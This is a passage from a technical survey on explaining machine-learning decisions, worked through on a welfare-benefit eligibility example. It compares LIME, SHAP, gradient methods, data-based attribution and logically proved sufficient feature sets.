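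Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item reporting checklist. In one of their worked examples, they apply it to a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They explain the model with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees.

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one record |
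| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display | The dataset's 14 columns |
| R3 | The reference | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| R4 | The meaning of absence, or the range of altered cases | Substitute reference values for absent features |
| R5 | The path or sampling scheme | TreeSHAP's exact procedure |
| R6 | Mathematical properties that hold or fail | Seven hold, including a zero score for features without influence |
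| R7 | Approximation error and randomness | None, because the computation is exact |
| R8 | A sanity check | Scores change almost completely when the model's weights are random |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness or stability | An error of 0.012 when predicting the effect of small random changes |
| R10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect |

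The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and the underlying literature search covered work up to the end of 2024, with one later addition. It would still suit a governor well. If someone removes the minus signs to make a chart clearer, a human analyst may remember the change, but a program receives only the numbers and cannot tell which features counted for or against approval. Storing the ten answers with each set of scores would also let an auditor reconstruct why the governor searched in the order it did.

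### Two critiques from 2026

Clear specifications are scarce well beyond scoring methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers keep inventing techniques before settling what an explanation should achieve. They had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed new methods and 56 per cent tested faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined a goal for explanation and 11 per cent included a study with users. These figures are rough, as the model agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of answers in a small check of 25.

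The same researchers asked 34 practitioners and researchers about a recent project. About 71 per cent had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. They chose a method mainly because it was easy to implement or well documented (53 per cent) or because it was popular (47 per cent), while 29 per cent cited rigorous research support. Nearly a quarter had not known which method to choose, and 44 per cent had not known how to check the quality of the result.

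Moshkovitz and colleagues want papers to state a precise goal, make claims that a test could refute, check faithfulness, name a real use, and evaluate the method in that use. They have human users in mind, but a governor could meet these demands more easily than most applications. For example, an experiment could refute the precise claim that the prover needs fewer steps with these scores than without them.

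In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call for the field to stop using after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust. They argue that an explanation simple enough for users to follow is too simple to be faithful to a complex model. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

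Much of this evidence concerns how people react to explanations, which matters less when the recipient is a prover. The objection that explanations are unfaithful to the model still applies. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this follows from the definition of a black box, because a model that a second model matched completely would no longer be a black box. Their argument does not rule out every explanation, since a proved sufficient set is exactly right about one decision without reproducing the rest of the model.

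Their preferred alternative is for qualified experts to verify a system's outputs, much as doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades based on clinical trials without fully understanding how it works. Benzmüller argues similarly for protective shells. On either view, an explanation is worth including only if it makes checking easier.

### Choosing a technique for the welfare benefit

The benefits office should first ask whether it needs a neural network. Its data is a table of 64 named columns, and people can follow a decision tree or a list of rules trained on such a table. Some rule learners use "m-of-n" conditions, which hold when at least m of n statements are true, as in the requirement of four contributions out of five. If a transparent model decides claims about as accurately as a network, the office can read its reasons directly and find exact sufficient sets with little computation.

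Suppose the office wants to keep its existing network. The columns correspond closely to the terms in the norms, so concept-based and text explanations would add work without adding information. Scores are enough if the governor only needs an order in which to try facts. If it also has to record something true about the network, such as "it would approve anyone with these values", it needs a proved sufficient set.

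The choice also depends on access to the network. An office that has the network's file can attempt a proof, but one that buys decisions from a supplier can only send queries. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that suppliers may limit the number of queries to stop users from gaming the system. An office with only query access has to rely on a query-based version of SHAP, LIME or a sampled rule, and should mark the result as unproved.

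A pensioner's claim can wait a few minutes, so it is sensible to compute scores first and start the governor's search with them. Meanwhile, a second program tries to prove that a set is sufficient within a fixed time limit. If the exact proof takes too long, a cautious approximation can supply a longer set that is still sufficient.

For the scores, the office should explain the network's output for "eligible", keep the signs, and compare the claimant with a varied sample of other claimants. It should also expect problems with patient type and distance, because the effect of one depends on the other and two separate scores cannot show this.

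A counterfactual can test for that dependence with a single query. The office changes only "out-patient" to "in-patient" and runs the network again. The altered claim fails under the rule. If the network still approves it, the network is not applying the distance condition correctly, and its explanations may well omit distance. The governor must then take the distance from the case file.

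## Scoring the input features behind one decision

The benefits office can score features with several methods, each of which defines a feature's share in a decision differently. The condition on patient type and distance illustrates these differences well because each input matters only in combination with the other.

For a hand calculation, we can reduce the condition to two yes/no inputs: is the patient an in-patient, and does the claimant live within 50 miles? The condition holds when the answers match. Let f(x) be the model's output for a case x, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the 84-year-old claimant, both answers are no, so the output is 1. If the two answers are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, the average output over all claimants is 0.5.

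### Altering one feature at a time

The simplest method replaces one value and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, xᵢ is its value in this case, and rᵢ is the replacement. Changing only "out-patient" to "in-patient" lowers the claimant's output from 1 to 0, so patient type scores 1. Changing only the distance answer has the same effect, so distance also scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output can never exceed 1. If the user draws the replacement at random instead, half the draws leave the answer unchanged, so each input scores 0.5.

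*Explaining by Removing* (2020) places this method in a large family of methods that measure the effect of removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they summarise the results. A network with 64 inputs needs a number for each one, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value with another.

Altering features one at a time can also miss features that compensate for each other's absence. If a claimant has paid all five contributions and the model follows the rule exactly, deleting any one contribution does not change the decision. All five therefore score zero, even though she would lose the benefit if two were deleted.

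Bench-Capon met a related problem in 1993. He ran his networks in reverse, from the "eligible" output back to the inputs, and measured how far each input moved from 0.5. Steging and colleagues point out that even if a network had perfectly learned a rule that two inputs must match, both inputs would stay at 0.5, because each is yes in half of the matching cases.

### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

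LIME alters many features at once and looks for a simple pattern in the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Describe the case by yes/no components that a person can understand, such as the presence of a word or a patch of an image.
2. Create altered cases by switching some components off at random, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each altered case by its closeness to the original.
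4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, limited to K components, and report its coefficients as scores.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered cases z. In the yes/no description z′, a 1 means that a component keeps its original state. g is the linear model, D is a measure of distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. When σ is small, only the closest cases have much effect.

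The neighbourhood's width, σ, can determine the scores. Suppose LIME samples all four combinations of the claimant's two answers equally often, and D² counts the changed answers. The best linear fit then gives each input a score of (1 − q) / (1 + q), where q = exp(−1/σ²). Each input scores 0.96 when σ = 0.5, 0.46 when σ = 1, and 0.12 when σ = 2. A narrow neighbourhood gives nearly the same result as flipping one answer. In a wide one, the effects mostly cancel, because changing the patient type breaks a match in some samples and creates one in others.

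A linear model can't represent a matching rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well g fits the sampled cases and showing the user the result. The office should do this routinely, since a poor fit would be a reason not to rely on low scores for patient type and distance.

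For tables of data, the user must also divide numerical columns into intervals. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) does this for heart-disease records with 13 features, using a procedure that takes the diagnoses into account. LIME's top three features for one patient were high cholesterol and a type of chest pain, which both counted towards disease, and a thallium test result that counted against it. Careless intervals could hide a legal threshold. If one interval ran from 25 to 75 miles, LIME would treat a claimant at 40 miles the same as one at 74, although the 50-mile limit lies between them.

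A LIME explanation with 5,000 samples took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network.

LIME exposed a serious flaw in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The top-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class.

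### Shapley values by hand

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is what they share. The score is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. There are n features in total, and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order, so φᵢ is the average change from adding i over all possible orders.

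For the distance condition, the expected output is 0.5 when nothing is known. It stays at 0.5 if we know only that the patient is an out-patient, because the claimant is equally likely to live on either side of the limit. It also stays at 0.5 if we know only the distance, but rises to 1 if we know both.

| Order | Change from patient type | Change from distance |
|---|---|---|
| Patient type first | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
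| Distance first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each input scores 0.25, and the two scores add up to the rise from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values always add up this way, but a reader can't tell from the equal scores that neither input has any effect alone.

A different calculation confirms the result. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, when absent features take their values from a set of reference cases, the score is the average of the scores against each reference case. This example has four equally likely reference cases, so the score is the simple average of four scores.

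| Reference claimant | Output | Patient type | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-patient, 50 miles or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In-patient, 50 miles or more | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-patient, under 50 miles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In-patient, under 50 miles | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fourth comparison produces zeros because the two orders cancel. In either order, the first change lowers the output by 1 and the second restores it. An office that used only this reference claimant would conclude that neither answer mattered, even though changing either one alone would make the claimant lose her benefit.

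The scores also depend on the background data. If the answers matched in 80 per cent of the office's past cases, for both patient types and on both sides of the limit, the starting value would be 0.8 and each input would score only 0.1 under the same rule.

### How SHAP approximates them

An exact calculation would need a value for every subset of the 64 features, which is far too many. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is a family of shortcuts. One samples random orders and averages the changes. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with the weights

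(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where M is the number of features, k is the number that keep their original values, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With 64 features, an altered case that keeps a single original value has a weight of 1/64, and so does one that keeps 63. A case that keeps 32 has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, though there are vastly more such cases. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the starting value and the actual output exactly. With these weights and every subset included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice the program samples subsets and gets an estimate.

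Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only feature scores with three properties, among explanations that add up such scores. The scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more in every combination. The proof takes the value function v as given, so it doesn't determine what it means for a feature to be absent.

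Users have two main ways to fill in the unknown features while holding the known ones fixed. They can take values from background cases as if the features were independent, or they can use only values that are plausible given the known features, which produces conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the distribution required for the second option is typically unknown and must be approximated. Many researchers call the first option "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for a third option, which follows the causal structure of the data.

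Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how much scores can differ between methods. In their example, a model squares one input, y, and ignores the other, x. The value x = 5 is very rare in the data and always comes with y = 5. In that case the model outputs 25, against an average of about 2.5. Conditional Shapley values split the difference equally between the two inputs, giving x about 11.25, because learning x reveals y. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional method gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, whereas substituting values from a single reference case gave them zero.

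Independent substitution can create combinations of inputs that never occur, and the model's output on them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers remain divided. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent substitution for almost all uses, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because independent substitution tests the model on unrealistic cases. For a governor that records which inputs a network used, independent substitution seems the better choice, because the record should not list a protected characteristic as an influence if the network did not use it.

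Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to a network that had correctly approved the 84-year-old's claim. Most of the twelve relevant features scored highly. The missing first contribution was the only feature with a noticeable score against eligibility. Gender, patient type and distance had little impact. The low score for gender is right for a woman of 84, but a governor that followed these scores would consider patient type and distance late, even though the derivation needs both.

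### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, software can quickly calculate the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes slightly. The gradient can serve as a score without a reference case, but an essential feature can have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, the claimant is 84, so a slightly different age would not change the decision, yet she qualifies only because she is past 60.

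Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference case r to the actual case x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from r to x. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r). A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations.

Yes/no inputs fit this method awkwardly because the line passes through values between yes and no. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, call the two answers a and b, and suppose that the network blends smoothly between them:

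f(a, b) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Each of the claimant's inputs scores 0.25, the same as its Shapley value, when the reference is the halfway point (0.5, 0.5). Each scores zero when the reference is (1, 1), which represents an in-patient's spouse living nearby. A trained network might behave quite differently at the in-between points, which don't correspond to any real claimant.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the input that limits the output, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to treat symmetric inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic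 Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four other sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets within a class of methods.

None of these results shows which reference case to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. For tabular data, a reference case of all zeros is often a poor choice. An all-zeros claimant would be a newborn with no capital. Compared with that claimant, a capital of £1,569 would get little or no credit, because £0 and £1,569 are both under the limit. An average case can hide a feature, as the married reference claimant did. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average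 height and weight gets zero credit for both.

The table compares the methods on the claimant's two inputs.

| Method | User's choices | Question behind the score | Score for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one feature | Replacement value | What happens to the output if only this feature changes? | 1 if the answer flips, 0.5 with random replacement |
| LIME | Neighbourhood, intervals, number of features reported | What is this feature's coefficient in the best linear imitation nearby? | Between 0 and 1, depending on the width |
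| SHAP | Background data, treatment of absent features | How much does learning this feature move the expected output, averaged over all orders? | 0.25 |
| Gradient | Coding and units of the inputs | How fast does the output change with a tiny change in this feature? | −1 with the smooth blend |
| Integrated Gradients | Reference case, number of steps | How much of the change since the reference case came through this feature? | 0.25 from the halfway reference, 0 from a nearby in-patient's spouse |

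Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Their reporting checklist therefore includes the user's choices along with the scores.

### Building scores from simple functions

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual list of desirable properties is the wrong starting point. Three of the standard properties are that scores add up, that unused features get zero, and that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They prove that any method with all three gives scores close to the gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from the reference, provided that the model is nearly linear and the scores vary smoothly with the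 model. Of the three, they keep only the property about sums of models.

The first model is simple enough to explain with confidence. It outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. In the two-feature example, a feature scores zero if its value is outside the rectangle's range for that feature. Otherwise, its score is the length of the rectangle's range for the other feature.

Suppose an out-patient's spouse must have resources of less than £3,000, on a scale from 0 to £10,000, and live at least 50 miles away, on a scale from 0 to 100. If both scales are converted to run from 0 to 1, the permitted range has a length of 0.3 for resources and 0.5 for distance. The claimant meets both requirements, so resources score 0.5 and distance scores 0.3. The stricter requirement scores higher because it rules out more people.

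A grid of small rectangles can approximate any continuous model. Adding up their scores and refining the grid gives, for the first feature,

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the model's average output with the first feature fixed and the other ranging over all its values. Scoring the rectangles differently leads to other methods, including versions that fill in missing features from conditional or independent distributions. The framework also gives exact formulas for decision trees and for neural networks built from ReLU units.

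To score a rectangle, the user still has to decide how much weight to give each region of possible inputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a first step towards calculating the best choice, but their result requires knowing in advance which features matter. The basic version also fails on the matching rule, because fixing either answer alone leaves the average output at 0.5.

### Tying scores to the data

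Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to using artificial cases to score features. By their definition, a valid score must come from an unmodified dataset that represents the cases the model handles. LIME does not meet this definition because it generates artificial neighbours, and neither do the usual versions of SHAP, because they mix values from different cases. Li and Ting accept that such methods can describe a model's behaviour over all possible inputs, but consider that less useful in practice.

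Their own method, DFAX, compares two groups of real cases for each feature:

φᵢ = pᵢ(xᵢ | same decision) − pᵢ(xᵢ | any other decision)

Here pᵢ is the estimated density of feature i in a group, which is roughly how common values near xᵢ are in that group. A claimant's age scores highly if similar ages are common among approved claimants and rare among refused ones. DFAX needs only a record of past decisions and makes no new queries to the black box, so it would suit an office that buys its decisions from a supplier.

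Li and Ting compared two versions with five other methods and a random ranking on ten datasets of tables, text and images. The deletion test replaces features with random noise, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks the model's probability for its original decision. A lower result is better because it means the probability fell faster. The insertion test restores features in the same order, and a higher result is better.

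| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DFAX, better version | 0.324 | 0.771 |
| DLIME, a variant of LIME that uses real neighbours | 0.460 | 0.661 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Random ranking | 0.571 | 0.584 |

SHAP did better than the random ranking on deletion but worse on insertion. DFAX was also the fastest on all three datasets for which Li and Ting report running times. In a test on breast-tumour data, they kept the 157 highest-scoring of 314 genes for each cell and replaced the rest with random values. The classifier repeated its original prediction for 95.6 per cent of cells with DFAX's selection and 79.5 per cent with DLIME's.

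The margins are large, but they don't show that DFAX identifies which features a model uses. Li and Ting tuned every method's settings on the same two measures, and both tests give the model the kind of artificial input that their definition bars from explanations. More seriously, two models that made the same decisions on the dataset would get the same scores, even if they relied on different features.

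DFAX also examines each feature separately. Under the matching rule, half of the approved claimants and half of the refused ones have an out-patient spouse, so the difference is zero. The same calculation gives zero for distance. Li and Ting plan to extend the method to groups of features, which could detect the match.

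## Finding sufficient features by logical proof

The scores for the claimant's patient type and distance ranged from −1 to 1 depending on the method, and none of them showed that her approval needs both answers together. A sufficient set lists the values that jointly guarantee the decision, so it shows this directly. Finding one requires a proof about the network instead of a sample of its behaviour.

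### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let v be the case to explain and f the model. A set S of features guarantees the decision if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → f(x) = f(v)

In words, every possible input that agrees with the case on the features in S gets the same decision. The complete list of features always passes this test, so a sufficient set must also lose the guarantee if any one of its features is free to vary. A shorter set may still exist. *FAME* gives an example with three features in which the first alone guarantees the decision, and so do the second and third together, so both sets qualify. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call any such set "subset-minimal" and the shortest "cardinally-minimal".

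A contrastive set C answers the opposite question, why the model didn't decide otherwise. It contains features that could change the decision while all the others keep their values:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside C) ∧ f(x) ≠ f(v)

Again, nothing in it may be superfluous. A contrastive set names the features to change, whereas a counterfactual also supplies their new values.

By the two formulas, the features in C can change the decision exactly when the features outside C fail to guarantee it. Every sufficient set therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could change the decision while leaving all the guaranteeing features alone, which is impossible. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set, and vice versa, so a program that has found all the sets of one kind can work out the other kind without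 querying the model again. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this result to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults, and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* credits the result with making it possible to list both kinds efficiently.

### The claimant's ten features

Suppose the benefits office has a network that learned the six conditions perfectly. The 84-year-old then has only one sufficient set, with ten features: age, the four paid contributions, spouse, absence, resources, patient type and distance. Gender isn't needed because she is past both pension ages, and the missed first contribution isn't needed because the other four payments are enough. The governor pruned these facts for the same reasons. The set also excludes the 52 noise features. Since there is only one sufficient set, each of its ten features forms a contrastive set by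 itself.

Small changes to her file alter the picture.

| Claimant | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| As in the file | One, with ten features | Ten single features |
| Aged 62 instead of 84 | One, with eleven features, because gender now matters | Eleven single features |
| All five contributions paid | Five, each leaving out a different contribution | Six single features and ten pairs of contributions |

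The last row illustrates the overlap rule. Each contribution is missing from one of the five sufficient sets, so no single contribution overlaps with all five, but any pair does. The rule therefore gives ten pairs, which altering one feature at a time missed.

A sufficient set reads as an if-then rule:

IF age = 84 ∧ contributions 2 to 5 paid ∧ spouse ∧ not absent ∧ resources = £1,569 ∧ out-patient ∧ distance = 74 THEN the network approves

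The rule has no exceptions among the possible inputs, so a prover can use it like any other premise. But it is very narrow. It covers an 84-year-old with exactly £1,569, but not an 85-year-old with the same amount. The office could try to prove a wider version, with "age at least 65" in place of "age = 84", but that requires another proof, which may fail.

### How VeriX finds a sufficient set

VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022, *VERIX*), a system built for image networks, prunes a model's features much as the governor pruned its facts. It goes through the features one by one, lets each vary together with those it has already freed, and uses a solver to check whether the decision can now change. If the solver proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the solver finds an input with a different decision, the feature returns to its original value and becomes part of the explanation.

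Wu and colleagues illustrate this with nine features.

| Feature tested | Already free | Can the decision change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No | Free |
| 2 | 1 | No | Free |
| 3 | 1, 2 | No | Free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Keep |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Keep |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | No | Free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Yes | Keep |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | No | Free |

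The explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8. Each "yes" also comes with an input that gets a different decision, so the procedure produces three counterfactuals without extra computation.

The second column matters because features can compensate for each other, as five paid contributions do. VeriX accounts for this by testing each feature with the earlier ones still free. The order of testing can determine which set VeriX finds, as in the governor's pruning.

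With the network that follows the rule, the 84-year-old's case takes 64 queries, 54 answered "no" and ten answered "yes". If gender is already free when the program reaches age, the solver might return a man of 40 as its counterexample. The result is reliable only if the solver never reports "no" without a proof. When a query runs out of time, the program can keep the feature. The set then still guarantees the decision, though it may contain an unnecessary feature.

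The method can also pick out features that people overlook. Wu and colleagues show an explanation for a handwritten "2" that includes parts of the dark background as well as the strokes of the digit. White pixels there could turn the "2" into a "0" or a "3", so the decision depends partly on those pixels being dark. Similarly, the decision about the claimant depends partly on their record showing no absence from the UK.

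### The case against Shapley values

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set. By the overlap rule, it also belongs to at least one contrastive set. An irrelevant feature belongs to no set of either kind, so it is never needed to secure or overturn the decision. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) set out to test how well the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values, and in doing so noticed that even the exact values conflict with relevance.

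Marques-Silva and Huang's clearest example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and it outputs 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the output is 0. If features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of feature 1. These three features form the only sufficient set, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

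The Shapley value of feature 1 is the average change in expected output when we learn that the feature is 0, over all the orders in which we could learn the features. Feature 1 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last.

| Other features already known | Expected output before | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
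| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change is 11/64, or about 0.17. The same calculation gives each of the other three features about −0.12. The one irrelevant feature therefore has the largest absolute score, and a governor that tried facts with larger absolute scores first would start with it.

The table also shows that feature 1's score comes from the rows in which at least one of the other features is unknown. In those rows, an output of 1 is still possible, and learning that feature 1 is 0 makes it more likely. In the last row, we know all the other features, which together guarantee the decision, so feature 1 contributes nothing.

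Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the signs of the scores don't justify the ranking. Feature 1 has a positive score, which counts towards an output of 1 and so against the actual decision, but feature 1 isn't needed to overturn the decision either.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7 per cent of these functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant feature had the top score for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often the problem affects a single decision, because each function has 16 inputs and is counted if even one of them has the problem. Out of 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, the first problem occurred in 105,184, or about one in ten, and the second in 1,664.

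Four features are very few, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that functions with each of these problems exist for any number of features from four upwards. Larger models can therefore have these problems too. The proof doesn't show how often trained models have them, because functions built for a proof, or drawn from a complete list, may be very different from a network that learned from data. NeurIPS rejected the proof paper in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of the paper with the decision tree.

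The welfare case contains a mild version of the conflict. Under the rule, the missed first contribution is irrelevant to the approval, but it had a noticeable SHAP score in the test by Steging and colleagues.

### Replies and repairs

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the criticism that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, and that a disagreement between them therefore refutes neither. It responds that it is hard to imagine a meaning for the scores that would not mislead a human decision-maker. It also quotes an influential earlier justification of Shapley values, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

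The quotation supports the critics less than it seems to. In Shapley's framework, a feature has no influence if it never changes the expected output, whichever other features we already know. Feature 1 in the decision tree does change it, because switching feature 1 flips the output when feature 2 is 1 and features 3 and 4 are 0. Its Shapley value correctly reflects that the model uses feature 1 in general, even though feature 1 is irrelevant to this particular decision. Huang and Marques-Silva's argument therefore seems decisive against treating high scores as a list of what guaranteed a decision, but much weaker against using Shapley values for other purposes, such as finding out whether a model uses a protected characteristic at all.

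Researchers have also proposed scores that respect relevance. Formal feature attribution gives each feature the share of all sufficient sets that contain it:

φᵢ = (number of sufficient sets containing i) / (number of sufficient sets)

In the decision tree, features 2, 3 and 4 score 1 and feature 1 scores 0. If the claimant had paid all five contributions, each contribution would score 0.8 because it appears in four of the five sets. The other six relevant features would score 1.

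Another repair keeps the Shapley formula but applies it to a different function, v(S), which is 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Features 2, 3 and 4 then score 1/3 each, because the decision is guaranteed only when S contains all three, and feature 1 scores 0. These scores resemble the indices that measure a member's power in a voting body, and *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) draws on the literature about those indices.

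These repairs have two drawbacks for a governor. They can require a complete list of sufficient sets, which takes far more work than finding one set, and Huang and Marques-Silva accept that their own score of this type will be difficult to compute for complex models. They may also give several features the same score. For the 84-year-old, both repairs score all ten relevant features equally, so they separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones but don't give an order in which to try them.

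Huang and Marques-Silva also found in their experiments that the SHAP software's ranking of features almost never matched the ranking by exact Shapley values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses this with provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks. Tight bounds would remove the approximation error, but they would not fix the decision tree's misleading ranking, which came from exact values.

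### What a proof costs

Checking whether a set of features guarantees a neural network's decision is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every network. Finding the shortest sufficient set is harder still, because under standard assumptions a polynomial number of these checks is not enough in the worst case. Most programs instead use the deletion procedure, which needs one check per feature and returns a set with no unnecessary features, though it may not be the shortest.

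Some model designs make the task easier. A neural additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results. For such a model, a program can find the smallest sufficient set of features with a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the number of features. But a sum of single-feature functions can't express the rule that patient type and distance must match. Refaeli and colleagues studied models that add components with several inputs, and proved that the task regains its full difficulty even when each component is limited to a small fixed number of inputs.

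They avoid this by using a stricter test, in which the free features can take different values in different components. For example, the patient could count as an in-patient in one component and an out-patient in another. Any set that passes this test also guarantees the decision in the ordinary sense, though it may be larger than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, the resulting sets were still considerably smaller than those from the standard deletion procedure.

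Most of the published speed figures depend on another simplification. VeriX and its successors let each free feature move only by a small amount ε, typically 0.01 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proof covers only images that are nearly identical to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that increasing ε from 0.007 to 0.012 raised the average size of an explanation for a handwritten digit from 59 to 219 pixels, and the average time from 53 to 110 seconds.

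Allowing only small changes would be useless to the benefits office. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. Patient type could not flip, her distance could change by about a mile, and her capital by perhaps £100. Nothing would cross a threshold, so a network that follows the rule would approve every permitted variation and the explanation would be empty. Wu and colleagues mention this special case and advise a larger ε. The office needs the original definition, in which free features range over all their possible values. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses this definition for neural networks.

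Two recent methods have made the bounded version considerably faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike to produce a smaller network, which outputs a range certain to contain the original network's output. If a set of features guarantees the decision in the smaller network, it also does so in the original. If the check fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the decision changes there too, the set does not guarantee it. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 per cent at each step.

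FAME can free many features at once. It calculates a conservative limit on how much each feature could reduce the margin by which the decision's score leads the alternatives. If the limits for a group of features add up to less than the margin, the whole group can vary together without changing the decision. FAME then recalculates the limits with that group free, which often allows it to free more features.

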